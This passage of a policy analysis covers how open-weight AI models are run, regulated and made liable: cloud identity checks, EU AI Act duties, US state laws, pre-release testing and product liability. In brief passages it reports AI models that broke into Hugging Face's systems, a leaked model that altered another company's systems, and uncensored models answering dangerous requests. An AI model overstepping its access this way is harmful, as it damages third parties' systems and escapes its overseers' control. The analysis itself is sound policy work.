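| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 4 | 58.5 gigabytes |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400 gigabytes |

Nvidia's RTX 5090, a top gaming card, has 32 gigabytes of memory. The compressed Qwen model fits easily, with room left for the conversation, which also uses memory. Kimi K3 would need at least 44 such cards by the formula, and 49 in practice, because its files total 1.56 terabytes. The release mixes 4-bit and 16-bit weights, according to a user's post on Hugging Face. The 4-bit format also stores a scaling number for each small group of weights.

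For each token, Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters, partly because it runs only 16 of its 896 "experts", which are separate blocks of weights. This reduces computation but not the memory needed, since the next token may need different experts.

An owner could leave most of the weights on a disk and read them as needed. At 4 bits, 104 billion parameters take up 52 gigabytes, which a fast home drive can read in about seven seconds. At seven seconds per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens could take two hours, and Kimi K3 always writes out its reasoning first, which adds tokens. Someone with one important question might accept the wait, but a scammer who wants thousands of personalised letters would not.

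Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for running Kimi K3, according to iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3’s open weights are here*. The same article reports that Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, offered Kimi K3 only through the cloud. A user who selects it in Ollama is therefore using a hosted service, and a company can log the prompts.

Someone who wants to run Kimi K3 without such a service must buy or rent the hardware. A cloud company that rents out the machine can identify the paying customer and knows how many chips they use and for how long, but it does not normally read what they type into a model they have installed themselves. If the customer uses confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chip is working on it, the company may be unable to read that text.

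### Identity checks for rented computing

In January 2024 BIS proposed a know-your-customer rule that would have required American cloud companies to identify, assess and track their foreign customers, as *Know Your Cloud Customer* (Egan, Simon and colleagues, 2024) explains. Each company would have needed a written programme for verifying identities, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024). If a customer was a business, the cloud company would have had to identify its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it.

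The proposal would also have required reports on foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Someone who rented a machine only to run Kimi K3 would have had their identity checked but would not have been reported.

The rule appears never to have taken effect. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) traces it to a 2021 presidential order on cyberattacks and parts of President Biden's 2023 order on AI. President Trump rescinded the 2023 order in January 2025. Two months later, *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed the rule as a proposal. The 2021 order does not depend on the 2023 order, so the government could presumably revive the identity checks without new legislation.

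Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who research AI policy, had suggested a narrower scheme in October 2023. Cloud companies would identify customers who buy enough computing power to develop a frontier model, keep records on them and report the high-risk ones to the government. Officials would adjust the threshold as technology changed. Egan and Heim saw an advantage in this over limits on chip sales, because a cloud company can suspend a customer at any time, while a chip maker can't take back a chip it has sold.

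A computing threshold meant for training would miss almost everyone who only runs a finished model. Running a model takes about two calculations per active parameter for each token, so Kimi K3 needs about 2 × 10²⁰ calculations to produce a billion tokens, which is enough for well over a million scam letters. Meta used more than 180,000 times as many calculations to train Llama 3.1.

Congress has concentrated on China's use of American chips through the cloud. On 12 January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22. The bill would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items, as it already does for exporting them (Crowell & Moring, 2026). It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from another location, according to a summary on Congress Docket. It had not become law by mid-November.

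A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, followed in June. It would let cloud companies voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). This might help a company that already suspects a customer, but it would not require anyone to check.

BIS then acted without waiting for Congress. Its rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows it will provide "significant" computing to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas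 data centres serving such companies must identify their end users.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. The unit multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so reaching the threshold would take roughly 760 of them. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, which would reach about a twelfth of the threshold if they were H100s. Newer chips score higher, but 64 of them would still fall well short.

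The four main schemes leave different gaps:

| Scheme | A small rental | A foreign cloud | Hardware the user owns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 proposal (apparently never adopted) | Covered if the customer is foreign | Covered only if it resells an American service | Not covered |
| Egan and Heim's scheme (a proposal) | Exempt | Covered only if other governments join | Not covered |
| Remote Access Security Act (not law) | Depends on the rules BIS writes | Possibly covered if it uses controlled American chips | Not covered when the user is beside the machine |
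| November 2026 rule (in force) | Exempt below the threshold | Covered if it uses controlled American chips | No customer to check, though buying the chips may need a licence |

None of the four schemes covers an American swindler who rents eight chips from an American cloud company for a weekend, because they are aimed at foreign customers or at very large amounts of computing. The cloud company will usually have his payment details, and the police can ask for them, but none of the schemes requires the company to verify that the details are his.

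A customer who dislikes the checks can also look for a cloud provider in another country. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of 30 countries where public clouds offer the kind of chips that AI models need. The United States and China together had 49 cloud regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. These counts may overstate the customer's choice, because American companies run many of the clouds in other countries.

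Gomes argues that restricting access without a supervised alternative pushes people towards clouds beyond the reach of Western rules. Much of the evidence concerns chip smuggling, including a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in under eight months. This shows that buyers will break the law when they can't get chips legally, but not that an ordinary customer would leave a cloud company over a request for identification.

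For hardware that people own, Gomes favours chips that could prove to an outsider what they are running, and limits on work that can't be proven this way. Such chips could cover machines that no cloud company runs. But the many graphics cards already in people's homes lack this feature and will keep working for years.

### The privacy objection

Identity checks affect many people who have done nothing wrong. A cloud company can't identify its foreign customers without asking every customer. Kelley Drye notes that the 2024 proposal would have required many companies to collect more information than they do now. The records would show who rents AI hardware and who owns the businesses that rent it, which would be valuable to thieves and to a government looking for its critics abroad.

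How much an identity check matters depends on what the customer wants to keep private. A clinic that rents a machine to analyse patients' notes mainly wants to keep the notes away from AI companies. The check would reveal the clinic's name but not the notes, so the clinic would lose little privacy. An exiled journalist may need to hide that she is a customer at all, so the check itself could endanger her.

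Checking who rents a machine is therefore easier to defend than monitoring what they do with it. Monitoring would remove a main reason for running a model privately. It could also defeat its own purpose. Gomes, quoting earlier research, notes that people are more likely to evade controls on computing when the controls seriously affect their privacy. Some would buy hardware instead, leaving no cloud company to identify them.

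### How much use is local

Nobody appears to have published a reliable estimate of how much open-weight use is hosted and how much is local. A hosting company can count the tokens it processes, but use of a model at home isn't reported to anyone. Download counts are a poor substitute because one download might come from a person who then chats with the model every evening for years, or from a company's server that fetches a fresh copy each time it restarts.

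A model's size gives a rough clue to where it runs. The popular gpt-oss-120b needs nearly twice the memory of the best gaming graphics card, so many of its downloads must go to companies' servers, rented machines or expensive workstations. Some of the people and companies downloading it are probably hosting it for others.

Gomes also cites a 2025 survey by the research firm Gartner, in which 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Such tools are typically hosted, which suggests that many people prefer a convenient service even when they have a reason to hide their use. The survey did not cover models on employees' own machines, so the missing ratio can't be calculated from it.

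### How soon home computers catch up

The share of local use may grow as home computers run better models. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, then costing under $2,500, could run models as good as the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier.

Its data include Qwen3 30B, a model released in July 2025 that fits on one gaming graphics card when compressed. It scored 53 on an index of general ability, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 on its release the previous December. Home users could therefore run a model that matched o1 on this index less than eight months after o1 came out, but GPT-5, released the following week, scored 69.

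Epoch AI warned that developers are more likely to tune small models for particular tests, so the lag in everyday use may be longer. *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029* predicts that, on computers costing roughly $1,000 to $5,000, everyday performance will trail test scores by a further 6 to 12 months. Epoch AI's estimate is more than a year old. Its *Open-weight models* page includes a May 2026 finding that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones, but this covers models far too large for a home computer.

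If the 2025 pace held, a model running on a gaming card would match Fable 5's June 2026 test scores by about June 2027, and its everyday usefulness perhaps a year later. The forecast gives a later date, 2029. On either estimate, verifying the customers of a leading hosted model would keep its abilities off home computers for a few years at most.

Even a short delay could help against cyberattacks, because software companies could use the newest models to find and fix flaws in their products before attackers can run equally good models unobserved. A delay would not prevent scam letters, because models that run on home computers can already write them.

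## Duties on the developer who releases the weights

A developer can test a model, describe its training data and adopt a copyright policy before anyone downloads the file. If a law requires this work at release, later copying doesn't undo it, and the regulator has to find only the developer. Most of the European Union's rules on general-purpose models are tied to their release. California and New York require less, and the US government's voluntary review seems to exclude open-weight models.

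### Who owes the EU's duties

The EU's AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can competently perform many tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ calculations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Commission enforces these rules and will follow its own reading, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

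A model's provider is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name or trademark, even free of charge. Placing a model on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU "in the course of a commercial activity". The Commission's examples include uploading the model to a public repository, offering it through a website and delivering a physical copy. Torrents aren't among the examples, but the Act's preamble lists "direct download" among the methods, so a magnet link that people in the EU can open almost certainly counts.

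The duties attach to the first supply, so they stay with the developer however many people copy the file afterwards. Ana, the volunteer who seeds a model, has none of these duties because she neither developed nor released it. Hugging Face is not the provider of a model that somebody else uploads. When a group trains a model together, the European Commission usually treats the coordinator as the provider. Covenant-72B, which was trained in one of the decentralised runs described earlier, took 5 × 10²³ calculations, which exceeds the Commission's threshold. Its organiser would be the obvious provider if it supplied the model commercially in the EU.

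The definition fits some releases badly. A hobbyist who publishes a model with no commercial purpose may not be placing it on the market. If a thief leaks an unreleased model, the person who supplied it isn't the one who developed it. The developer might still be bound if it was using the model internally, because the Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market when that use is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Andrš (2026) raises this question in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* about OpenAI, whose models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to OpenAI, a research model it had never released played the broadest confirmed role.

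### What open-source models are spared

The Act exempts developers of some open models from part of the paperwork. *Article 53*, as published on the European Commission's page, lists four basic duties and lifts two of them for models under a free and open-source licence, provided that the weights and information about the model's design and use are public. Developers of these models who are based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. None of these exemptions apply to models with systemic risk, meaning those that are among the most capable and could do serious harm on a large scale.

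| Duty | Free and open-source model | The same, with systemic risk | When the developer can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Spared | Bound | Before release, with updates |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Spared | Bound | At release, with updates |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Spared | Bound | Before release |
| Adopt a copyright policy | Bound | Bound | Before training |
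| Publish a summary of the training content | Bound | Bound | At release |
| Test for systemic risks and reduce them | Does not apply | Bound | Mostly before release |
| Report serious incidents | Does not apply | Bound | Afterwards, if it hears of them |
| Protect the model against theft | Does not apply | Bound | Until it publishes the weights |

The copyright policy and the training summary are still required because publishing the weights reveals little about the training data. Inspecting every weight may not show which books the developer used.

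The Commission interprets "free and open-source" strictly. A licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or redistribution, or requires a further agreement once a user passes a certain size. A developer may sell optional support and restrict uses that would seriously endanger the public, but it may not charge for the model itself. Many models that people call open source would not qualify. Kimi K3, for example, would not qualify because its licence requires large hosting businesses to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot.

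Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, argues that the Act's real exemptions are very limited and that it discourages people from maintaining open projects in Europe. She also complains that the Act never precisely defines open-source AI systems, which rewards companies for releasing "openish" ones. The Commission's strict reading partly answers the second complaint, at least for models, but narrows the exemption further.

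The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that line. According to Recital 97, part of the Act's preamble, such models should "always" carry the relevant duties because of the harm they could do. An open licence is a reasonable substitute for some documentation, since anyone can examine the model, but not for finding out whether the model can help someone attack a power grid.

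Two of the extra duties become much less effective once the weights are public. A developer will seldom hear of incidents on home computers, and it can't prevent the theft of a file that anyone can already download.

### A release by magnet link from China

If Moonshot had published Kimi K3 only as a magnet link, with no Hugging Face page, it would still be the provider, because it developed the model, released it under its own name and is a business. The Act applies to providers wherever they are based, so being in China would not exempt it.

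Kimi K3 probably counts as a model with systemic risk. At six calculations per active parameter per token, training its 104 billion active parameters would pass the threshold of 10²⁵ calculations after about 16 trillion tokens, roughly the number Meta used for Llama 3.1 two years earlier. Moonshot would then have to notify the Commission, appoint a representative in the EU, test the model and perform the other duties in the table. Even if the model didn't have systemic risk, its licence would prevent Moonshot from using the open-source exemption.

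Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Moonshot sells subscriptions in Europe, it has customers and income to lose there. A fine would be harder to collect from a Chinese laboratory that only posts magnet links, because it may have no European customers or income and a Chinese court is unlikely to enforce the Commission's fine. If the laboratory appointed a European representative, the representative would have to keep documents and answer questions but would not have to pay the fine.

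The Commission can also require a provider to recall a model from the market. Moonshot could delete its post and switch off its own seeding computers, but Ana and everyone else who had downloaded the model would keep their copies.

So the law binds Moonshot in all these cases, but authorities can enforce it against the company in only some of them. The torrent makes little difference to either result. A Chinese laboratory with no European business would be about as hard to fine if it had used an ordinary website. The torrent mainly affects the recall, because an ordinary host could at least take down the main copy.

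Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have longer to comply, until 2 August 2027. The European Commission won't make them retrain the model if that is impossible or disproportionately costly.

### People who modify a model

Someone who modifies an open model can become the provider of the new version, but only if the change is significant. The Commission's rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A new provider's duties normally cover only the modification. But if the original had systemic risk, the new provider takes on the full set of systemic-risk duties.

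Hardly anyone working at home will reach that threshold. If the original model took 10²⁵ calculations to train, a third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, which would take a graphics card doing 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second more than a thousand years. Training a model to stop refusing requests takes a tiny fraction of that computation, so the person who does it usually has no duties under these rules. The Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet the threshold and expects the number to grow.

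A measure based on computing works for changes that make a model more capable, but it works poorly for the removal of safeguards, because a small change can make a model that refuses to help with an attack comply. The underlying standard is broader. It covers any significant change in the model's "generality, capabilities, or systemic risk", and the Commission calls the one-third figure only indicative. The Commission could therefore argue that someone who strips the safeguards from a very capable model has changed its systemic risk enough to become a provider. But that person may be anonymous and may have had no commercial purpose.

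It is more useful to place legal duties on the original developer. The European Commission justifies the threshold partly by arguing that a developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk, which implies that it should foresee the effects of smaller ones. A developer that publishes weights knows that somebody will remove the model's refusals, probably within days, so its risk assessment ought to cover the model without them.

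### Developers who exclude the EU

Suppose an American laboratory releases a model at home, and a company in Porto builds it into a tutoring app for Portuguese schools. The laboratory is the model's provider in the EU, even if it never offered the model there. But if the laboratory has excluded distribution and use in the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products, the company in Porto becomes the provider instead.

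The duties then fall on a company that can test the model but can't write an honest summary of training data it has never seen. It may have to choose another model, which protects Portuguese pupils from the undocumented one but doesn't affect people who download it themselves. If the exclusion holds, a copy that a student in Porto gets by torrent and runs at home seems to have no provider.

A developer can exclude the EU in one sentence of its licence, but people in Portugal can still download the model over BitTorrent. It is unsettled whether the exclusion would count if the developer made no effort to enforce it. A partial exclusion probably wouldn't count. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, withholds rights from individuals and companies based in the EU but lets people there use products that others build with the model. The Commission says a developer must exclude that use too.

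### The amendments of July 2026

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed and simplified several parts of the AI Act but did not change the duties of model providers. From 2 December 2026, it also bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

The ban covers putting a system on the market or into service, as well as using it. A supplier breaks it if the system is intended for making such images, or if it foreseeably and repeatedly produces them "without requiring significant technical modification" and lacks reasonable safeguards. The Act's prohibitions also apply to open-source systems, according to Practice Source's *The AI Act has been published in the EU Official Journal*.

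The legislators took into account what a developer can control. The preamble suggests cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse and filtering its output. A provider that still controls the system, for example through a website, may also have to follow up cases of misuse. When someone bypasses the safeguards, what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider released the system, and the preamble gives open-source releases as an example. A developer that published an image generator can fix the next version and warn people about the old one, and the law probably doesn't require steps it cannot take.

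The ban has two limits that matter when people run models locally. It applies only to AI systems, and the Act treats a model as a component that needs further parts, such as an interface, to become a system. A file of weights alone may therefore fall outside the ban, but an app that bundles those weights with a button for undressing people in photographs is plainly covered. The Act's definition of a deployer, the person who uses a system, also excludes personal, non-professional use. Someone who makes such images at home for personal use may break the criminal law but probably doesn't break this ban.

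### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, both deal with catastrophic risks from the largest models. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it to resemble California's law. The main remaining difference is how quickly developers must report incidents.

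| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations | The same |
| Developers with the fullest duties | More than $500 million in yearly revenue | The same |
| By the time of release | Publish a safety framework, and a report on the model that summarises its risk assessments | Much the same |
| After release | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report them within 72 hours |
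| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Neither law exempts open weights. SB 53 treats making a model available for others to copy or modify as deploying it, so a developer must publish its report before or when it posts a magnet link. The duty to report incidents works less well for open weights, for the same reason as in Europe. One kind of incident in SB 53 involves unauthorised access to the weights, which can't happen once the developer has offered them to everyone.

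The laws mostly require disclosure. An early version of the RAISE Act would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but a later revision removed that rule. A developer that honestly reports alarming test results and then publishes the weights may still have complied in full, unless its own safety framework promised not to release such a model.

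The thresholds also leave out most open-weight models. Llama 3.1 took 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, well under half of the 10²⁶ required. By the earlier arithmetic, Kimi K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach that figure, ten times the number needed to cross the European threshold. For now, these statutes bind the companies behind the biggest closed models far more than anyone who publishes weights. That could change quickly if one of those companies published the weights of a model that size.

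### Gaps that governments chose to leave

The US government runs a voluntary safety review for leading AI models and has published little about it. The review "apparently" excludes open-weight models, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). MacCarthy attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies. They wanted to prevent restrictions on Chinese open models and, in his view, won more than they needed.

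If he is right about the exclusion, the review could cover Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 but omit the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, whose weights Meta plans to publish. Meta can still switch off Muse Spark 1.1, which reached the internet during security testing through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's systems. It could not switch off Muse Spark 1.2 once the weights were public. A developer could even avoid scrutiny by publishing its weights, although few companies would give away a valuable model for that reason alone.

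California made a more considered exemption in its law on age signals. AB 1043, enacted in 2025, requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age or birth date at account setup and to tell apps which age range the user is in. Apple and Microsoft can do this easily enough, but Linux, a free operating system, comes in many versions, some of which volunteers maintain without any central accounts. Slater (2026) reports in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that open-source developers warned that smaller projects might have to stop serving users in the state.

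Legislators saw that no one was suited to bear the duty and, instead of forcing it on someone, responded with a revision, AB 1856. It excludes from the definition of "operating system provider" anyone who distributes the software under a licence that lets recipients "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado took a similar approach. If California applies the law in this form, a teenager with a Linux laptop will send apps no age signal, and neither she nor the volunteers will have evaded the law.

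Slater concludes that a duty should match what a person actually knows and controls. California's exemption only roughly follows that principle because it depends on the licence. It covers a company with paid staff and a central account system if the company's licence is open enough, but not a volunteer whose licence forbids modification. The EU's rule for models is stricter because no licence exempts a developer whose model has systemic risk.

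The exemption also does less harm for an age signal than it would for model testing. Without the signal, an app or website can still check ages itself, and a chatbot operator in California must either do so or treat everyone as a minor. But if nobody tests a dangerous model before release, no later company is certain to test it.

### The case for testing before release

In July 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He opposes a ban on open weights and calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But because developers can't recall published weights or easily monitor their use, he wants testing to happen before release. The tests would cover help with cyberattacks and biological weapons, and whether the model behaves safely. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities,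 would be exempt.

Anthropic sells closed models, and rules that burden open ones could help its business. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) points out that a rich laboratory can afford testing more easily than a small open-source team can. The law firm accepts that less capable models should be exempt for this reason, but doesn't want AI laboratories to set the threshold alone.

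Much of the disagreement is about whether wide access to powerful models helps attackers or defenders more. Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organisations signed a letter that summer arguing that open weights contribute to security. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where making and distributing a vaccine against a new virus takes years. Mishcon de Reya offers the break-in at Hugging Face as a counterexample from computer security. OpenAI had reduced its models' refusals for a test, while the people defending Hugging Face were using commercial models that restricted the skills they needed. Both may be right about their own examples, since a programmer can fix a software flaw much faster than a country can vaccinate its population.

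A common objection to testing is that criminals won't use the model that was tested. The developer submits a model that refuses harmful requests, it passes, and within minutes of release somebody removes its refusals. MacCarthy reports that Andrew Yoon, research director of the non-profit CivAI, asked a Chinese open model with its refusals removed how to make poliovirus to start a pandemic, and it answered. This doesn't establish that the answer would have worked, but it does show that the original refusals offered little protection.

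MacCarthy replies that people can strip safety features from closed models too, and that this possibility is no reason to leave the features out. This is true but doesn't fully answer the objection, because the company behind a closed model can still monitor its users and suspend their accounts.

A better answer is to test the model as a criminal would use it, with its refusals removed. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its researchers trained copies to be as dangerous as they could make them in biology and cybersecurity. The copies still fell short of the level that OpenAI classes as high risk. Because this kind of test measures what the weights can do without refusals, the result remains valid if someone later removes the refusals. The EU's AI Act already requires "adversarial testing" of models with systemic risk, and the Commission could require this form of testing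 for open weights.

Even a good test shows only what the testers could get the model to do at the time. Two years later, someone with better training data or better software built around the same weights may get more out of them. The developer can't take back published weights if that happens, so a sensible regulator would ask for a wider margin of safety before release than it would for a hosted chatbot.

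Testing also needs consequences, and MacCarthy wants to ban models that fail. The ban would have to reach foreign developers too. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because an epidemic would threaten it too. MacCarthy wants the United States to make compliance with its safety rules a condition of selling there. This would give a laboratory like Moonshot a reason to comply if it wants American customers, but a laboratory that gives its weights away and wants nothing in return would have no such reason.

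## Compensation for harm when no service provider stands behind the model

A developer can run every test the law requires and still publish a model that contributes to an injury. To be compensated, the injured person needs a defendant who is liable and can pay.

Suppose a lab publishes the weights of a general-purpose model. Somebody known online only as Quill retrains it so that it never refuses a request or adds a safety warning, and shares the result by torrent. Peter, who lives in Hamburg, runs Quill's version on his laptop and asks how to clear a blocked drain. He gets instructions to combine two cleaning products, without the warning that the lab's version would have included. He follows them, and the resulting gas drifts into the flat below and damages the lungs of his neighbour Nadia, who loses €80,000 in earnings.

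### Claims that depend on carelessness

Under ordinary German law, a person who carelessly injures someone else has to pay for the harm. Nadia could try this claim against anyone who handled the model:

| Defendant | What Nadia must prove | Can she find them? | Can they pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peter | He used the chemicals carelessly | Yes, he lives upstairs | Probably, if he has liability insurance |
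| Quill | Removing the warnings was careless and led to her injury | Probably not | Unknown |
| A volunteer who seeds the torrent | Sharing the file was careless, and mattered even though others were sharing it too | Perhaps, through an internet address | Seldom |
| The lab | Releasing the model was careless and led to her injury, despite what Quill and Peter did | Yes | Yes, if it is a large company within a court's reach |

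Peter is the obvious person to sue, because the bottles carry warnings and a chatbot's advice is a poor excuse for ignoring them. Most German households have private liability insurance, which typically covers accidents like this one. If Peter had meant to poison Nadia, his insurer would refuse to pay, and she would depend on his savings.

Quill is much harder to pursue. A torrent doesn't reveal who made it, and the first person to seed it may have left the network long ago. Even if her lawyer traced Quill to a student in another country, Nadia might collect very little from a judgment.

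That leaves the lab as the only other defendant likely to have €80,000. But it will argue that it acted responsibly and that Quill and Peter caused the injury.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) lets injured people claim compensation without proving carelessness. Nadia would have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered harm, and that the defect caused it. The lab could not rely on a licence that offers the model "as is", because the directive forbids contracts that limit liability to an injured person.

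The new rules cover products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write them into national law, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) counted three countries that had adopted their laws and eight, including Germany, that had published bills. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally can't base a claim against a private company on the directive itself.

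Older models mostly stay under the previous directive, from 1985, which doesn't mention software. Which directive applies depends on when the developer first supplied the product in the EU, so a copy of Kimi K3 downloaded in 2030 probably remains under the old rules. This section therefore assumes that Nadia's lab released its model in 2027.

**Is a file of weights a product?** The new directive treats software as a product however the supplier delivers it, and names AI systems as an example. But it excludes information, including "the mere source code of software". The lab could argue that weights are only numbers, which do nothing until another program runs them. Nadia would reply that weights are made to be run, and that the directive also covers intangible components. She has the better argument, though no court has settled the point.

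Nadia faces another difficulty because her injury came from bad advice. An Austrian newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when it should have said minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a skin reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the newspaper was not a defective product. The lab would compare its model to the newspaper. Nadia could answer that the newspaper printed a writer's mistake, whereas the model produced the dangerous answer itself. She would have an easier case if the model had been controlling a machine that hurt her.

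Whether the lab is liable depends partly on whether it supplied the model commercially, because the directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied "outside the course ...". Uploading a model to a public repository is not commercial in itself. A university group that publishes a model for research would probably owe Nadia nothing under these rules.

A company can't escape the directive by charging nothing, because it also covers products that businesses give away. If the lab published the weights to attract customers to its paid service, a court could well call the release commercial. Moonshot has a paid service and a restrictive licence, so it would have trouble claiming the exclusion for a model like Kimi K3 released next year.

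A business that builds someone else's free model into its own product is liable for the model's defects. If a Hamburg company sold a household-advice app based on the university's model, Nadia could sue the company even though she couldn't sue the university. But she has no such company to sue, because Peter got his copy from a torrent.

Quill probably doesn't count as a manufacturer. Someone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it commercially takes on a manufacturer's liability, but Quill gave the model away as a hobby. The rule would apply if Quill sold subscriptions to the model. Gomes lists product liability for people who deploy modified models as a legal response to the removal of safeguards, but this liability covers only those who act commercially.

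### Whether the lab must answer for Quill's changes

The lab's best defence is that its own version would have warned Peter. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market.

Nadia could argue that the model was defective from the start because its safeguards were so easy to remove. Under the directive, a third person's act does not reduce a manufacturer's liability when a defect also contributed to the harm. The preamble gives the example of an attacker who exploits a security flaw. If a court accepted the comparison, the lab would owe Nadia full compensation despite what Quill and Peter did.

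But the standard for a defect is the safety that the public is entitled to expect, and nobody has yet shown how to build refusals that reliably survive retraining. A court might decide that the public isn't entitled to expect such refusals, or that a developer who can't safeguard a dangerous ability shouldn't release a model that has it. The second argument is stronger for a model that can attack a hospital's computers than for one that knows household chemistry.

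The lab's licence gives Nadia another argument. A manufacturer loses the defence about later defects if the change was within its "control", and the directive defines control to include modifications by others that the manufacturer "authorises or consents to". An open licence expressly lets anyone modify the model. The lab would reply that it gave general permission and never approved the removal of warnings, especially if its licence forbids that. On a literal reading, though, letting anyone modify the model could keep the lab responsible for their modifications.

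Nadia's case would also be hard to prove. Peter's laptop may hold the conversation, but the lab has no record of it, and the model may answer differently when an expert repeats the question. A hash could at least show that Peter's file matches the one in Quill's torrent. The court could order the lab to disclose its test records, and would have to presume a defect if the lab refused. If the case is excessively difficult to prove for technical reasons, Nadia need only show that a defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, and she doesn't have to explain how the model works internally.

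### When the lab is outside Europe

A person injured by an imported toaster can usually sue somebody in the EU. If the manufacturer is abroad, the EU's product liability directive makes the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative liable or, if neither exists in the EU, the company that stores and dispatches the product. If the injured person can't identify any of these, they can ask a distributor to name one. The distributor becomes liable itself if it doesn't name one, or its own supplier, within a month.

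A model distributed by torrent may have none of these substitutes. Ana, the volunteer who seeded a model in the earlier examples, is not a distributor because she isn't acting commercially. A Chinese lab that only posts a magnet link may have no importer, warehouse or European shop. Peer-to-peer distribution therefore weakens Nadia's claim, although it makes little difference to fines under the AI Act.

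Nadia might regain her claim if the AI Act requires the lab to have a European representative. The representative isn't responsible for regulatory fines, but it appears to meet the liability directive's definition of an authorised representative, which would make it liable to her. Given that liability, anyone representing an open-weight developer would want a large fee and good insurance.

Even a strong claim under the directive covers only injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial loss, so the pensioners in the earlier example couldn't use it to recover their savings. A claim against the manufacturer normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. If people are still running the lab's model in 2040, anyone harmed in a new accident that year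 would be too late to claim against the lab under these rules.

### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022 for claims based on fault. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* describes the proposal's two main features as a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault caused the harm and a power for courts to order disclosure about high-risk AI systems.

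In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would probably drop its AI liability proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). The formal notice followed on 6 October 2025, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

The proposal would have helped Nadia prove a claim against the lab or Quill, but it wouldn't have helped her find Quill. Its disclosure power might not have covered a general-purpose chatbot on Peter's laptop. The proposal mattered more to people with financial losses, who can't use the product liability rules and still have to prove fault and causation under each country's own law.

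Some members of the European Parliament want to revive it. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Socialists and Greens called for a new liability act, while the centre-right Swedish member Arba Kokalari argued that the AI Act was enough. But the AI Act doesn't help somebody in Nadia's position, because it mainly provides for fines, which don't go to injured people.

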